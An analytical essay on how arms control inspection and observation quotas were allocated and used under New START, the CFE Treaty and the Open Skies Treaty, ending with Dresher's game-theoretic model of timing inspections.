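Critics of the treaty argued that ten inspections a year could not show whether Russia was keeping to 1,550 warheads. Ivan Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists, quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, replied that Russia had to declare how many warheads each missile carried, so inspectors only had to catch a false declaration, not estimate the total. If Russia had put extra warheads on 10 percent of its missiles, inspectors checking ten missiles at random in a year would have had a 65 percent chance of picking at least one of those. If it had put them on 20 percent, the chance would have been 89 percent.

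Oelrich's figures assume that all ten inspections go to missile bases, but Type One inspections were also the only way to check bombers at their air bases. If three of the ten went to air bases, the chance of catching the 10 percent violation would fall to 52 percent. If only 1 percent of the missiles had carried extra warheads, a year's ten inspections would have had about a 10 percent chance of finding one, and 90 inspections over nine years would have had only a 60 percent chance.

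The Obama administration accepted this because it did not think small violations mattered much. Defense Secretary Robert Gates told the Senate that Russia could not cheat on a militarily significant scale, both because of the verification regime and because enough US nuclear forces would survive an attack whatever Russia did. The United States also had spare warheads that it could load onto its own missiles. Edward Warner, who represented Gates in the negotiations, stressed deterrence instead. In testimony reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*, he said that each side would know the other had "a significant capability to uncover discrepancies".

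Critics also objected to the loss of the permanent inspectors at the Votkinsk missile plant. Under New START, Russia only had to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant, so that US satellites could look for it. Supporters had a better case here. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Soviet Union had built dozens of mobile missiles a year in the 1980s, while Russia was adding fewer than ten. At that rate, Russia would have struggled to keep 700 deployed missiles and bombers, let alone build a secret reserve. The Bush administration had also left permanent monitoring out of its own 2008 proposal.

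### Nine years of full use

The United States and Russia each used all 18 of their New START inspections in the first treaty year, from February 2011 to February 2012 (State Department, *New START Treaty Implementation Update*, 2012). On 14 February 2012, a Russian team arrived in the United States and a US team arrived in Moscow to begin the second year's inspections. Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department's acting arms control chief, told reporters that when Russia announced an inspection, the United States would often announce one about a day later (Air & Space Forces Magazine).

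A State Department table, *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two* (2012), lists the inspections made by 18 October 2012. The United States had made nine Type One and five Type Two inspections, leaving four, and Russia had made seven and five, leaving six. Both had used the rest by February, when the treaty year ended. Brookings' *New START Turns Four* (2015) confirms that each side made all 18 inspections in each of the first four years.

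For later years, the published totals combine both sides' inspections, but each side's number can be worked out from them. Fedasiuk (2018), in *U.S., Russia Meet New START Limits*, reports 252 inspections by February 2018. That equals seven years at the combined maximum of 36 a year, so both sides must have used their full quotas. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* (2020) gives 328 by April 2020, including four that year. The other 324 equal nine years at that maximum.

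| Treaty years beginning in February | Inspections allowed, both sides | Carried out | Unused | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 to 2014 | 144 | 144 | 0 | 144 |
| 2015 to 2017 | 108 | 108 | 0 | 252 |
| 2018 and 2019 | 72 | 72 | 0 | 324 |
| 2020 | 36 | 4 | 32 | 328 |
| 2021 to 2025 | 180 | 0 | 180 | 328 |

The two governments kept using all eighteen inspections a year through Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 and the dispute over the INF Treaty. Equal quotas probably helped, because a government that skipped an inspection would have seen less than the other side and could not have made up the visit the following year under the treaty. Full use also suggests that both sides found even the eighteenth inspection worthwhile, although officials may simply have wanted to match each other.

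### Six years without an inspection

The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic. Both sides accepted the pause and kept exchanging data and notifications. In February 2021 they extended the treaty for five years, which entitled them to a combined 180 more inspections. The US Defense Department expected visits to resume on 1 November 2021, but two weeks later the State Department indicated that they had not (Arms Control Association, 2021).

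In August 2022 the United States tried to send an inspection team, and Russia turned it back. Russia then announced that it was temporarily exempting all its sites from inspection. It complained that sanctions had made it hard for its inspectors to get visas and fly to the United States, and that this gave Washington a one-sided advantage. It also objected that the United States had tried to inspect without prior notice while the two sides were still discussing how to restart inspections, according to the Arms Control Association.

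Russia based this exemption on a clause in the protocol that let a state close a facility to inspectors in exceptional circumstances. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that the negotiators meant the clause for rare cases, such as an air base busy with a military operation or damaged by a natural disaster. The clause set no limit on how many facilities a state could exempt or for how long. Russia could therefore reduce the number of inspections from 18 to zero and still maintain that it was following the treaty. A cap of, say, three exempt sites at a time would have ruled out that argument, though it would not have forced Russia to admit inspectors.

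The United States did not accept Russia's reading. In January 2023 the State Department told Congress that it could not certify Russian compliance, because Russia was refusing inspections and would not reschedule a meeting of the treaty's joint commission. On 21 February Russia announced it was suspending the treaty. Reciprocity, which had kept both sides inspecting for nine years, now gave each a reason to refuse the other's inspectors. The United States responded in stages, and that June it revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and refused clearance for their flights (The Washington Times (2023)). The U.S. State Department (2023) offered to reverse these steps if Russia returned to compliance.

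Satellites could still count silos and submarines, but not the warheads inside a missile. Russia had also stopped sending notifications, and the U.S. State Department (2025) reported that this deprived the United States of a main source of information on which weapons Russia was eliminating or converting.

In September 2025 Russia proposed that both countries keep to the treaty's limits for a year after it expired, but did not propose resuming inspections. The United States did not respond, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Over its 15 years the two sides used 328 of a possible 540 inspections, or 61 percent.

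Two days later, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) noted that the two sides had reportedly reached an informal understanding not to do anything drastic for six months while they talked. When the six months were up, a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue at all and that Moscow saw no point in further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). President Trump wants a three-way treaty that includes China, which has resisted, partly because its arsenal is much smaller (Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms*, 2026). In November 2026 Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik.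 That agreement in principle gives none of the three countries a right to conduct inspections.

### Verification without inspectors

If Russia will not admit inspectors, the two countries could try to do without them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes an interim agreement that would keep New START's limits, restore notifications and data exchanges, and replace visits with what it calls "cooperative technical means". Each side would help the other count its weapons by satellite, for example by opening silo doors as a satellite passed overhead and painting identifying codes on mobile launchers and bombers.

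Warheads are difficult to count. One option is to expose the front end of a missile while a satellite passes overhead. Unlike an inspector with a radiation detector, a satellite could not tell a warhead from a decoy, so the count would be only an upper limit. The other option is to assume a fixed number of warheads for each missile, much as New START counted one for each bomber. That would need no inspection, but it would bring back the kind of error that more than doubled the US count under START I.

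A quota would still be useful under such an agreement, because no state would open every silo on request. Suppose each side could name ten missiles a year for display at short notice. If Russia had put extra warheads on 10 percent of its missiles, ten displays would have a 65 percent chance of including at least one of them, the same as ten Type One inspections. Displays would cost less than visits and reveal less about the base, so a host might agree to more of them, and 40 a year would raise the chance to over 98 percent. This assumes that the host could not remove the extra warheads between the request and the satellite pass. Under New START, the host had to stop work on warheads within an hour of learning which site would be inspected, and a team arrived within a day to see whether anything looked wrong. Without a team, satellites would have to watch the chosen silo closely until its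 door opened.

The federation acknowledges that its plan would leave more uncertainty than on-site inspections. The plan's main advantage is political, since Russia objects to intrusive inspections and the plan requires none. It might also suit China and other nuclear states that have never accepted foreign inspectors at their missile bases. But the host would still have to open its silo doors, and Russia has already stopped sending data and notifications, which are less intrusive.

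## Dividing inspections among NATO allies

New START had only two parties, but the CFE Treaty had 16 NATO members on one side, all interested in inspecting the same Eastern armies. The treaty set each state's passive quota, the number of inspections it had to accept, as a percentage of its units, but the *Protocol on Inspection* left each group of states to divide the right to inspect among its members.

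The negotiators left this gap deliberately. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*, US officials explain that the parties could not agree on a formula for active quotas, and that the United States in particular wanted the flexibility to settle the matter within NATO. The treaty required each state only to announce its active quota in advance, by 15 January in most years.

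An announced quota did not guarantee a state its inspections, because no country had to accept more than its own passive quota. Hungary, for example, reported 58 units in February 1991, so it would have had to accept 11 inspections in the treaty's first 120 days. If all 16 allies had announced one inspection each in Hungary, it could have turned away the last five teams to arrive. NATO's members did announce more inspections in total than the Eastern states had to accept, so without coordination they would have had to compete to arrive first.

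### The Verification Coordinating Committee

In December 1989, US Secretary of State James Baker proposed a NATO verification staff that would coordinate inspections and help allies monitor compliance. Koulik and Kokoski report that several allies rejected the idea, mainly because they feared that American views would dominate the staff. The United States had by far the most experience with inspections, and no other ally had its full range of satellites.

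In 1990 the allies created the Verification Coordinating Committee, with two representatives from each government. It could discuss national plans and prevent conflicts between them, but each government still judged whether an Eastern state had violated the treaty. The committee also decided how many inspections each ally would make. A working staff, the Verification and Implementation Coordination Section, then scheduled the inspections.

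### From a formula to 45 inspections

According to the official US history published by the Federation of American Scientists, the committee started from the number of inspections each ally had to accept:

Starting active quota = (ally's passive quota ÷ NATO's total passive quota) × Eastern group's total passive quota

An ally that had to accept a tenth of the inspections in NATO would thus start with a tenth of the inspections in the East. The table applies this rule to the 251 inspections NATO planned for the first 120 days, using the numbers of units the allies reported in February 1991.

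| Ally | Units reported | Share of NATO's units | Starting share of 251 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 470 | 24.7% | 62 |
| France | 236 | 12.4% | 31 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 11.8% | 30 |
| Italy | 190 | 10.0% | 25 |
| United States | 169 | 8.9% | 22 |
| Canada | 13 | 0.7% | 2 |
| Luxembourg | 2 | 0.1% | 0 |
| Iceland | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The official history puts the US share slightly lower, at 8 percent, which would have given the United States 20 inspections. After what the history calls "heated debate", the committee gave it 45, or about 18 percent. That left the other 15 allies 206 inspections to share instead of 231, an average cut of 11 percent.

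The United States argued that its contribution to NATO went well beyond the number of its units. The formula disadvantaged it because the treaty counted only units stationed in Europe, and most American forces were elsewhere. The United States also had experience from the INF Treaty, and the money and aircraft to carry out many inspections. The European allies replied that the United States was only one of 16 members, and that they wanted a part in checking armies on their own continent.

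The formula gave more inspections to allies with more units, which was fair because they bore more of the burden of hosting inspectors, but a state's need for information does not depend on how many units it has. Iceland had no units and would have received no inspections, although it had as much reason as Luxembourg to care about Soviet forces. The formula also did not take account of whether an ally could use its share. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Final Preparations*, the United States, Germany, France and Britain had set up or expanded inspection agencies by 1991, while Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands had small staffs in their defence ministries or general staffs. The German centre had 400 people by July 1992, partly because it had absorbed East Germany's verification unit.

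Some of the smallest allies did not want to pay for inspection teams, so they transferred inspections to the United States on condition that their inspectors could join the American teams. The treaty had no explicit rule for transferring active quotas, but it did not forbid a state from changing the number it had announced. It also allowed an approved inspector from any treaty state to serve on another state's team. A team could have nine members, so the United States could include an ally's inspector without giving up much of its own capacity.

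### A country and three days

NATO had to fit 251 inspections into 120 days, or slightly more than two a day. It also had to respect the treaty's limits on how many teams could be in one country or at one site at once. The working staff gave each ally blocks of three days and assigned an Eastern country to each block. With no more than two teams at a time in a country, NATO could fit 80 blocks there in 120 days.

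More allies wanted to inspect Russia than any other Eastern state. Assigning the countries centrally gave each ally at least some inspections in the places that mattered to it, and stopped the best-equipped agencies from taking most of the Russian quota. Each ally still chose which unit to inspect. Koulik and Kokoski note that many NATO governments had been unwilling, for security reasons, to share detailed inspection plans, and under this arrangement they had to tell their allies only the country and date.

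The treaty allowed a team 84 hours in a country for two inspections, but each three-day block in the schedule was 12 hours shorter than that. The United States made 22 trips to a single site and 11 to two sites. Later in the period, it sometimes received two consecutive blocks, which gave its teams six days.

The allies shared their results through a NATO database called VERITY, so an ally with two or three inspections could learn from all the others. Coordination also helped them put pressure on a host. In October 1992, during the dispute over the boundaries of Russian bases, German, American and French teams inspected units at Naro-Fominsk in quick succession. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Declared Site Access*, a Russian general at first wanted to refuse the French team because an American team was already at the site. But Russia had redrawn the base as several separate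 sites, so he had to let the French in. A few days later the United States sent another team, this time with a Danish and a French member, to show that the complaint was not only American.

### What the two groups carried out

The United States made 44 of its 45 inspections in the first 120 days. It cancelled a mission to Georgia because civil unrest there would have put the inspectors at risk, according to *U.S. Baseline Inspection Operations*, from the Federation of American Scientists.

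The Eastern states used much less of their quota. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted 188 inspections by the former Warsaw Pact states in the same period, about half of what they were entitled to (GAO 1993). Russia made 105 of these, and no other former Soviet republic made any. Several of the new states had few arms control experts and little money, and some were at war. In July 1992, a British minister told Parliament that Britain would have to receive about 30 inspections and expected to make about as many (Hansard 1992). By December, Britain had made 21 and received only seven, according to Hansard.

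Unused Eastern inspections were lost, whereas a NATO ally that did not want its share could pass it to another. The allies could therefore use more of their inspections than they would have under 16 separate national quotas, at least while some members were willing to carry out extra ones.

After the first 120 days, places on other states' inspection teams mattered more than national quotas. The table gives the US inspection agency's figures, published by the Federation of American Scientists. Quota inspections are visits to declared units and challenge inspections. Reduction inspections did not count toward the quota.

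| Period | US-led quota inspections | US-led reduction inspections | Inspections with Americans on another state's team |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to November 1992 | 44 | 5 | 9 |
| Year to November 1993 | 18 | 49 | 86 |
| Year to November 1994 | 17 | 47 | 89 |
| Year to November 1995 | 15 | 41 | 50 |
| November 1995 to March 1996 | 38 | None | 56 |

In the first year of the treaty, the United States led about 20 percent of NATO's reduction inspections and took part in about 65 percent. American inspectors saw 94 percent of the equipment that the former Warsaw Pact states destroyed or converted. A government can therefore see much more than its quota of led inspections would allow if its allies let its inspectors join their teams.

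GAO doubted that places on other allies' teams were worth the money. It estimated that they had cost the United States more than $2 million in a year, and that sending a quarter fewer inspectors on reduction inspections would have saved $500,000. Relations with the East had improved, and the allies shared their findings anyway. But inspectors who are present can ask questions and notice things that a written report leaves out, and the guest inspectors also trained one another. By 1993 almost all NATO teams were multinational, and some included inspectors from former Warsaw Pact states.

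### Inspecting members of one's own group

The treaty also let a state inspect each member of its own group up to five times a year. Each of these inspections counted against the inspected state's passive quota, leaving one fewer for the other group.

Koulik and Kokoski calculated that the six Warsaw Pact states could in principle make 150 inspections of one another in a year, if each made five inspections of each of the others. Passive quotas would have limited them to far fewer. During the years of reductions, when the quota was 10 percent of units, the five smaller states had to accept between five and 18 inspections each, or 57 altogether, and other Pact members could have used all of these. The Soviet Union had to accept 91, of which the other five could have used at most 25, leaving 66 for NATO. The Pact could therefore have used up 82 of the 148 inspections its members had to accept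 and closed every member except the Soviet Union to NATO inspectors for the year.

The treaty forbade states to use inspections to evade verification, so the Eastern states could not lawfully inspect one another just to keep NATO out. But that motive would have been hard to prove, because once the Warsaw Pact had dissolved, its former members had good reasons to check on their neighbours, especially Russia. The Soviet Union's collapse had also increased the group to 13 states by July 1992, so one member could have received up to 60 inspections a year from the other 12, if its quota was that large.

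GAO found that the former Warsaw Pact states used their right to inspect one another, while NATO's members agreed not to inspect each other. Nobody kept a central record of inspections among Eastern states before June 1994, so it is unclear how many inspections NATO lost as a result. The allies also could not know in advance how many inspections of Eastern states would be left for them to divide, which was one reason they announced more than the likely total.

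The division between the groups mattered less as relations improved. In early 1991, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Poland asked for all parties to share inspection results, and NATO responded cautiously. NATO opened its training courses to Eastern inspectors in 1993 and extended the VERITY database to almost all treaty states in 1994, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

### The committee's later work

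By 2007 there were far fewer inspections to divide. A leaked American cable, the US Mission to NATO's *RFG and Readout of VCC and VCC Experts Meeting* (2007), describes how the committee divided the following year's CFE inspections outside Russia. Each ally received one, which left eight for the nine allies due to receive a second. The committee dropped Romania because it ranked lowest on a scale the allies had agreed earlier. The allies then bid for supplementary inspections in the treaty's flank regions and for three paid inspections in Ukraine.

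There were so few inspections that a strictly proportional rule would have given many allies less than one inspection each. Giving each ally one inspection first and using the scale only for the remainder avoided this, though it favoured small allies.

Russia had just suspended its participation, and Germany suggested waiting before dividing up the inspections in Russia. Belgium, Canada, the Netherlands and Turkey wanted to go ahead, and the committee allocated the inspections provisionally, using the previous year's data. The United States took four ordinary inspections in Russia and two supplementary ones, with up to four more if no other ally wanted them. Agreeing on the shares could not force Russia to accept inspections, but it kept NATO ready to carry them out if Russia resumed participation.

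At the same meeting, the allies coordinated visits under the Vienna Document, a separate agreement under which European states, the United States and Canada exchange military information and accept inspections and evaluation visits. The United States agreed to lead inspections in Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kazakhstan and Russia, and an evaluation visit to Croatia with a Bulgarian guest. Bulgaria would lead an evaluation visit to Bosnia and Herzegovina with an American guest.

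NATO's page *Verification Coordinating Committee (VCC)*, updated in December 2022, describes the committee as the alliance's main body for decisions on implementing and verifying conventional arms control agreements. The committee includes every member state, reports to the North Atlantic Council and tries to keep allies from duplicating one another's work. A separate task force sets arms control policy. The allies have suspended the CFE Treaty since that update, so the committee no longer has CFE inspections to divide.

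## Allocating observation flights each year under the Open Skies Treaty

The Open Skies Treaty required former adversaries to agree on how to divide flights, whereas NATO's committee divided CFE inspections among allies with similar aims. The treaty's parties fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory, with cameras sharp enough to distinguish a tank from a truck, and each year they must agree on who flies over whom. NATO members and former Warsaw Pact states signed the treaty in March 1992, and it took effect on 1 January 2002. At its peak it had 34 parties, any of which could block the annual distribution.

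### How many flights each state must accept

FAS's *Quotas and Maximum Flight Distances* reproduces the passive quotas that the negotiators wrote into the treaty's Annex A.

| Flights a year | Original parties |
|---|---|
| 42 | United States; Russia and Belarus together |
| 12 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Turkey, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
| 7 | Norway |
| 6 | Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg together; Denmark; Poland; Romania |
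| 4 | Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Spain |
| 2 | Portugal |

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes these quotas as based "loosely" on territory. Portugal and Hungary are almost the same size, but Hungary has to accept twice as many flights. Canada is about 33 times as large as Italy but has the same quota. The treaty partly makes up for this by allowing longer flights over large countries. A flight over Canada can cover up to 5,000 or 6,000 kilometres, depending on the airfield, while one over Italy can cover at most 1,400.

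The figure of 42 came from bargaining over how many flights a host could tolerate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty*, US analysts concluded that their country could host one flight a week without exposing sensitive military activities. In 1990 the United States therefore offered to accept 52 flights a year and asked the Soviet Union, which had more than twice as much land, to accept 110. The Soviet Union proposed 30 for each alliance, with no more than 15 over any one country. It later raised its own figure to 25, and after the failed coup of August 1991 it agreed to 52.

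When the Soviet Union broke up, Russia offered to accept 40 flights a year, because it had about 76 percent of Soviet territory and 76 percent of the earlier figure of 52 is roughly 40. The negotiators settled on 42 for each side. This method started from the burden on the host, unlike the American estimates of how many flights it would take to find hidden missiles. That was reasonable for a treaty meant mainly to build confidence, especially since the United States and Russia already had satellites for detailed surveillance.

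### How many flights a state may make

A state's active quota can be as large as its passive quota, so Italy may make up to 12 flights a year even if no other state asks to fly over it.

The *Treaty On Open Skies* also limits how many of these flights a state can make over one country. A state may use no more than half of its own active quota on any one party, and no more than half of that party's passive quota. The lower limit applies, with halves rounded up. Germany could therefore make at most six flights over Russia and Belarus, half of its own quota, while the United States could make 21. Russia could make only one flight a year over Portugal.

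The wording of the cap is awkward because, read literally, the treaty's own first distribution breaks it. The treaty defines a state's total active quota as the sum of the flights it receives in a particular year. The United States received nine flights in the first distribution, so a cap of half, rounded up, would be five, but eight of the nine were over Russia and Belarus. The negotiators presumably meant half of the maximum number of flights a state could receive.

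For that first distribution, the negotiators limited the flights over each country to 75 percent of its passive quota, rounded down. A quota of 42 flights became 31, a quota of 12 became nine, and Portugal's quota of two became one. The table shows how they allocated flights over three of the parties.

| Flights over | Maximum at 75% | Allocated | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and Belarus | 31 | 28 | United States 8; Britain, France and Germany 3 each; Canada, Italy, Norway and Turkey 2 each; Benelux, Denmark and Poland 1 each |
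| Ukraine | 9 | 9 | Britain, Czechoslovakia, Germany, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Turkey 1 each; one shared by the United States and Canada; one shared by Italy and Turkey |
| United States | 31 | 4 | Russia and Belarus 4 |

The United States asked for as many flights as it was allowed, but it wanted to fly over the same countries as its allies. Only Russia and Belarus asked to fly over the United States, and they wanted just four flights.

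Ten states wanted a total of 11 flights over Ukraine, two more than its limit of nine. The negotiators met all 11 requests by having two pairs of states share flights, since each shared flight counted only once against the limit. The partners could also split the cost.

The 75 percent limit was temporary. Once the treaty was fully in operation, a state had to accept flights up to its whole passive quota if others requested them. The annex suggested raising each state's original share in proportion, which would have given the United States 10 or 11 flights over Russia and Belarus.

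### One annual round

Each autumn, the parties decide on flights for the following calendar year, after first submitting lists of the flights they want. Russia submitted its list for 2019 on 28 September 2018.

In early October, an informal working group chaired by Germany compares the lists of requested flights. If the requests for one country exceed its passive quota, delegates have to reduce them, combine them into shared flights or persuade a state to fly elsewhere. A state that gives up a flight can still buy the images from another state's flight, so it loses less than it would by giving up a CFE inspection.

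The working group's agreement then goes to the Open Skies Consultative Commission, the treaty's decision-making body in Vienna, which must adopt it by consensus. The commission adopted the agreement for 2019 on 22 October. From January, each state can use its flights when it wants, as long as it gives at least 72 hours' notice before its team arrives. The team then presents its route, and the flight can begin 24 hours after arrival.

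A state that does not need a flight can transfer it to another party, but only if the country to be overflown agrees. This gives that country more control than inspected states had under the CFE Treaty, where NATO allies passed inspections to one another without asking the Eastern states. The cap of half a quota also applies to transferred flights, so one state cannot collect most of the flights over a neighbour.

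### Who flew over whom in 2017

Spitzer (2018) reports in *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime* that the parties made about 100 flights in 2017. The original passive quotas alone add up to 225, and eight more states joined between 2002 and 2005, so the parties used less than half of what the treaty allowed.

Russia and Belarus were the exception because other states made all 42 permitted flights over them. The United States made 16 of these flights, and the other states made the remaining 26. Russia made 42 flights over NATO members, including seven over the United States. Ukraine flew over eight Western countries and joined three shared flights over Russia, led by the United States, Canada and Sweden.

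The United States initiated an agreement among NATO members not to fly over one another. They therefore flew mostly over Russia and Belarus, with a few flights over states such as Ukraine, Georgia and Bosnia and Herzegovina. The United States could not have come close to using its nominal quota of 42 flights, because it could make at most 21 over Russia and Belarus and six over Ukraine, and few other countries remained.

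The annual negotiation was therefore mostly about dividing 42 flights over Russia and Belarus. A strict division by size of quota would have favoured the United States, which needed aerial photographs least. The agreed distribution left flights for states without their own reconnaissance satellites. The Baltic states, for instance, flew each year over the nearest Russian military district. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg hosted flights but did not make any, and valued the treaty mainly for building confidence.

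### How one flight stopped the others

In 2018 the parties made no quota flights because Russia and Georgia could not agree on one. The dispute dated from their war of August 2008, after which Russia recognised two breakaway Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states. The treaty forbids flights within ten kilometres of the border of a state that is not a party. In May 2010 Russia invoked this rule to reject a US-Romanian flight plan that came close to Abkhazia. No other party to the treaty recognised Abkhazia as a state, so the others considered its border with Russia part of the Russian-Georgian border and open to flights.

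Russia flew over Georgia once a year from 2004 to 2011, sharing each flight with the United Kingdom. In April 2012 Georgia announced that it would no longer allow flights with Russian participants and would not fly over Russia. Frear (2017) describes this as a response to Russia's policy on the border zone. Russia tolerated the ban for several years, and the annual distribution of flights continued.

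Russia tried and failed in 2016 and 2017 to regain a flight over Georgia. In October 2017 it refused to drop its request for a 2018 flight, and Georgia refused to approve any distribution that included one. Because the parties approved all the flights together, they had no distribution for 2018. Crews kept in practice that year with training flights. *Goodbye, Open Skies?* (Graef, 2020) describes an extraordinary flight that several states made for Ukraine in December 2018, outside the quota system.

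The two governments agree on most of these events but not on who was to blame. Russia's Foreign Ministry accused Georgia of a "totally unjustifiable breach of its obligations" and criticised other parties for protecting it, according to Interfax's *Distribution of quotas for 2019 observation flights does not remove problem* (2018). Georgia held that Russia had caused the dispute by treating occupied Georgian land as foreign territory, according to Agenda.ge's *Russia makes temporary concessions to Georgia in OSCE aerial surveillance programme* (2018). Georgia would allow Russian flights only if Russia stopped raising the issue of the two regions' status under the treaty.

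The treaty obliges every party to accept flights, and Spitzer points out that it does not provide for suspending this obligation towards one country, as Georgia did with Russia. But Russia had restricted flights first, on the basis of a border that no other party recognised. Georgia's refusal was the immediate cause of the deadlock, although Russia could have ended it at any time by dropping one request out of 42.

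In a formal statement on 23 April 2018, Russia again asked to fly over Georgia, apparently to remove Georgia's main argument. Its Foreign Ministry later maintained that the statement had answered the last objection based on the treaty. GIP (2018), a Georgian research institute, infers from Russian sources that the parties were discussing ending the ten-kilometre restriction. The commission meets in private, so outsiders cannot check exactly what Russia offered.

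The deadlock ended that autumn, when Russia left Georgia off its list for 2019. It reserved the right to ask again.

The consensus rule allowed Georgia to hold out, and Georgia had little to lose from a year without flights because it had already given up its flights over Russia. The United States lost 16 flights and Russia lost 42. A dispute between two parties had affected everyone before. From January 2011 to July 2012, the commission could take no decisions because Greece and Turkey disagreed over whether its agenda should mention Cyprus's application to join.

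### What a default rule would have changed

If the parties cannot agree within three weeks on the distribution for a particular state in the annual review, the treaty provides that the previous year's distribution for that state "shall remain unchanged".

This rule would have kept the 2017 arrangement for Georgia, with no Russian flight over the country, and let the other parties go ahead with about 100 flights elsewhere. Neither Spitzer nor the Russian ministry explains why this did not happen. The parties may have treated the distribution as a single package that needed everyone's consent, so a disagreement about one state blocked all of it.

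A more effective rule would take effect without a decision. For example, the previous year's entire distribution could apply again on 1 January unless the parties had agreed on a new one. Georgia could then have kept Russia out for another year but could not have stopped the other flights. Russia would still have had a grievance, but it could not have pressured Georgia's allies by threatening to stop all flights.

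Such a rule favours whoever was content with the previous year's distribution. Georgia could have used it every year to maintain a ban that the treaty does not permit. The opposite default, under which a host must accept any request within its quota, would have favoured Russia. Negotiators who want neither outcome could limit the dispute's effect to one flight instead of 100 by setting that flight aside, letting the others proceed and giving the two states a deadline to settle the matter or take it to an arbitrator.

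Repeating last year's distribution also works badly when membership changes. In October 2021, with Russia about to leave, some states still applied to fly over it in 2022, and Russia refused. Graef reports in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* that the parties again failed to agree. An automatic repeat would have given the parties many flights over a country no longer in the treaty, so the rule would have had to cancel those flights and keep the rest.

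### The American and Russian withdrawals

The United States announced in May 2020 that it would leave the treaty, and its withdrawal took effect on 22 November. According to Janes, the United States cited Russia's refusal to allow flights close to Abkhazia and South Ossetia, and restrictions on using a refuelling airfield in occupied Crimea. The dispute behind the 2018 deadlock thus contributed to the American decision, even though the parties had agreed on quotas for 2019 and later agreed on them for 2021.

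Russia could no longer fly over the United States, but America's allies could still fly over Russia. Russia demanded written guarantees that the allies would not pass their images to Washington and would let it photograph US bases in Europe. In December 2020 it gave the other parties until 1 January to accept, and 16 European states refused. Russia began withdrawal procedures in January 2021, though it suggested it might reconsider if the United States returned. In May the Biden administration told Moscow that the United States would not rejoin, and Russia left on 18 December.

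The U.S. withdrawal only modestly reduced the number of flights Russia could make, since just seven of its 42 flights in 2017 had been over American territory. But the exchange had become one-sided, because the United States no longer accepted flights and could still hope to see images of Russia through its allies, and the quota rules did not address this.

Russia also dissolved its group with Belarus, which had relied on Russian aircraft. Belarus remains in the treaty, but a Belarusian diplomat quoted by Belarus.by acknowledged that the country had no observation aircraft or trained personnel of its own. The diplomat estimated that the two withdrawals had reduced the area covered by the treaty by 80 percent.

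### What the remaining parties do

The 32 remaining parties have few flights to compete for. Most of them had wanted to fly over Russia, and Canada had made more than half of its flights over Russia and Belarus. Soon after Russia decided to leave, Katarina Kertysova of the European Leadership Network still saw value in flights over Ukraine, Georgia and Bosnia and Herzegovina, according to the Arms Control Association's *Members Discuss Open Skies Treaty After Russia Withdraws*. War has since ruled out flights over much of Ukraine, because unarmed observation aircraft cannot enter a war zone.

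NATO members now fly over one another, which they used to avoid. The German government's annual arms control report, *Rüstungskontrolle, Abrüstung, Nichtverbreitung 2025*, lists 12 observation and training flights in 2025 in which Germany took part or was overflown. Eight were over NATO countries, including Norway, Canada, France and Romania. Two were over Georgia and two over Bosnia and Herzegovina.

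These flights keep crews trained and allow states without aircraft to take part, partly because Germany lends out its plane. They reveal little that allies could not learn by asking one another. In May 2025, Bosnia and Herzegovina, which chaired the treaty's fifth review conference that October, made a flight over Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg.

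## Timing inspections over the year and running out of quota

Once states have divided up a quota, each has to decide when to use its share. If a state makes its last inspection in March, the host knows that no more visits are due before the new year. But a state that saves its last inspection for later may never use it, and unused inspections usually lapse, as 212 did under New START.

### Dresher's inspection game

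In 1962, Melvin Dresher modelled the choice of when to use a limited number of inspections as a game, for cases such as checks on military production or on seismic events under a test ban. Ferguson and Melolidakis's *On the Inspection Game* describes the same problem as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler.

In Dresher's game, the year is divided into several periods. In each one, the inspecting state decides whether to inspect and the host decides whether to cheat, each without knowing the other's choice. An inspection always catches a violation in the same period but does not reveal earlier ones. The host sees every visit, so it knows how many are left. The inspecting state scores +1 if it catches a violation, −1 if it misses one and 0 if there is none, and the host gets the opposite score.

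With two periods and one inspection, the inspecting state's score depends on what the two sides do in the first period.

| First period | Host complies | Host cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | −1 | +1 |
| Wait | 0 | −1 |

If the inspecting state inspects in the first period while the host is complying, it has no inspections left for the second, and the host can then cheat without being caught. The top-left score is therefore −1. If the inspecting state waits and the host complies in the first period, it will inspect in the second, so the host complies again and the score is 0.

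Neither fixed plan works. A state that always inspected first would miss a violation in the second period, and one that always waited would miss a violation in the first. It should therefore choose at random, with a probability p of inspecting first that leaves the host nothing to gain from either choice:

- If the host complies in the first period, the average score is −1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = −p.
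- If the host cheats in the first period, the average score is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

Setting −p equal to 2p − 1 gives p = 1/3, and the average score is −1/3 in both cases. The inspecting state should therefore wait two times out of three. The host's best reply is to cheat in the first period with probability 1/3. If both play this way, a violation occurs in five cases out of nine, and the inspecting state catches it in one of those five.

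### A whole year

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives a general solution. For n remaining periods, m remaining inspections and a host that plans one violation, the formulas under Dresher's scoring are:

Average score = −C(n−1, m) / S(n, m)

Probability of inspecting now = S(n−1, m−1) / S(n, m)

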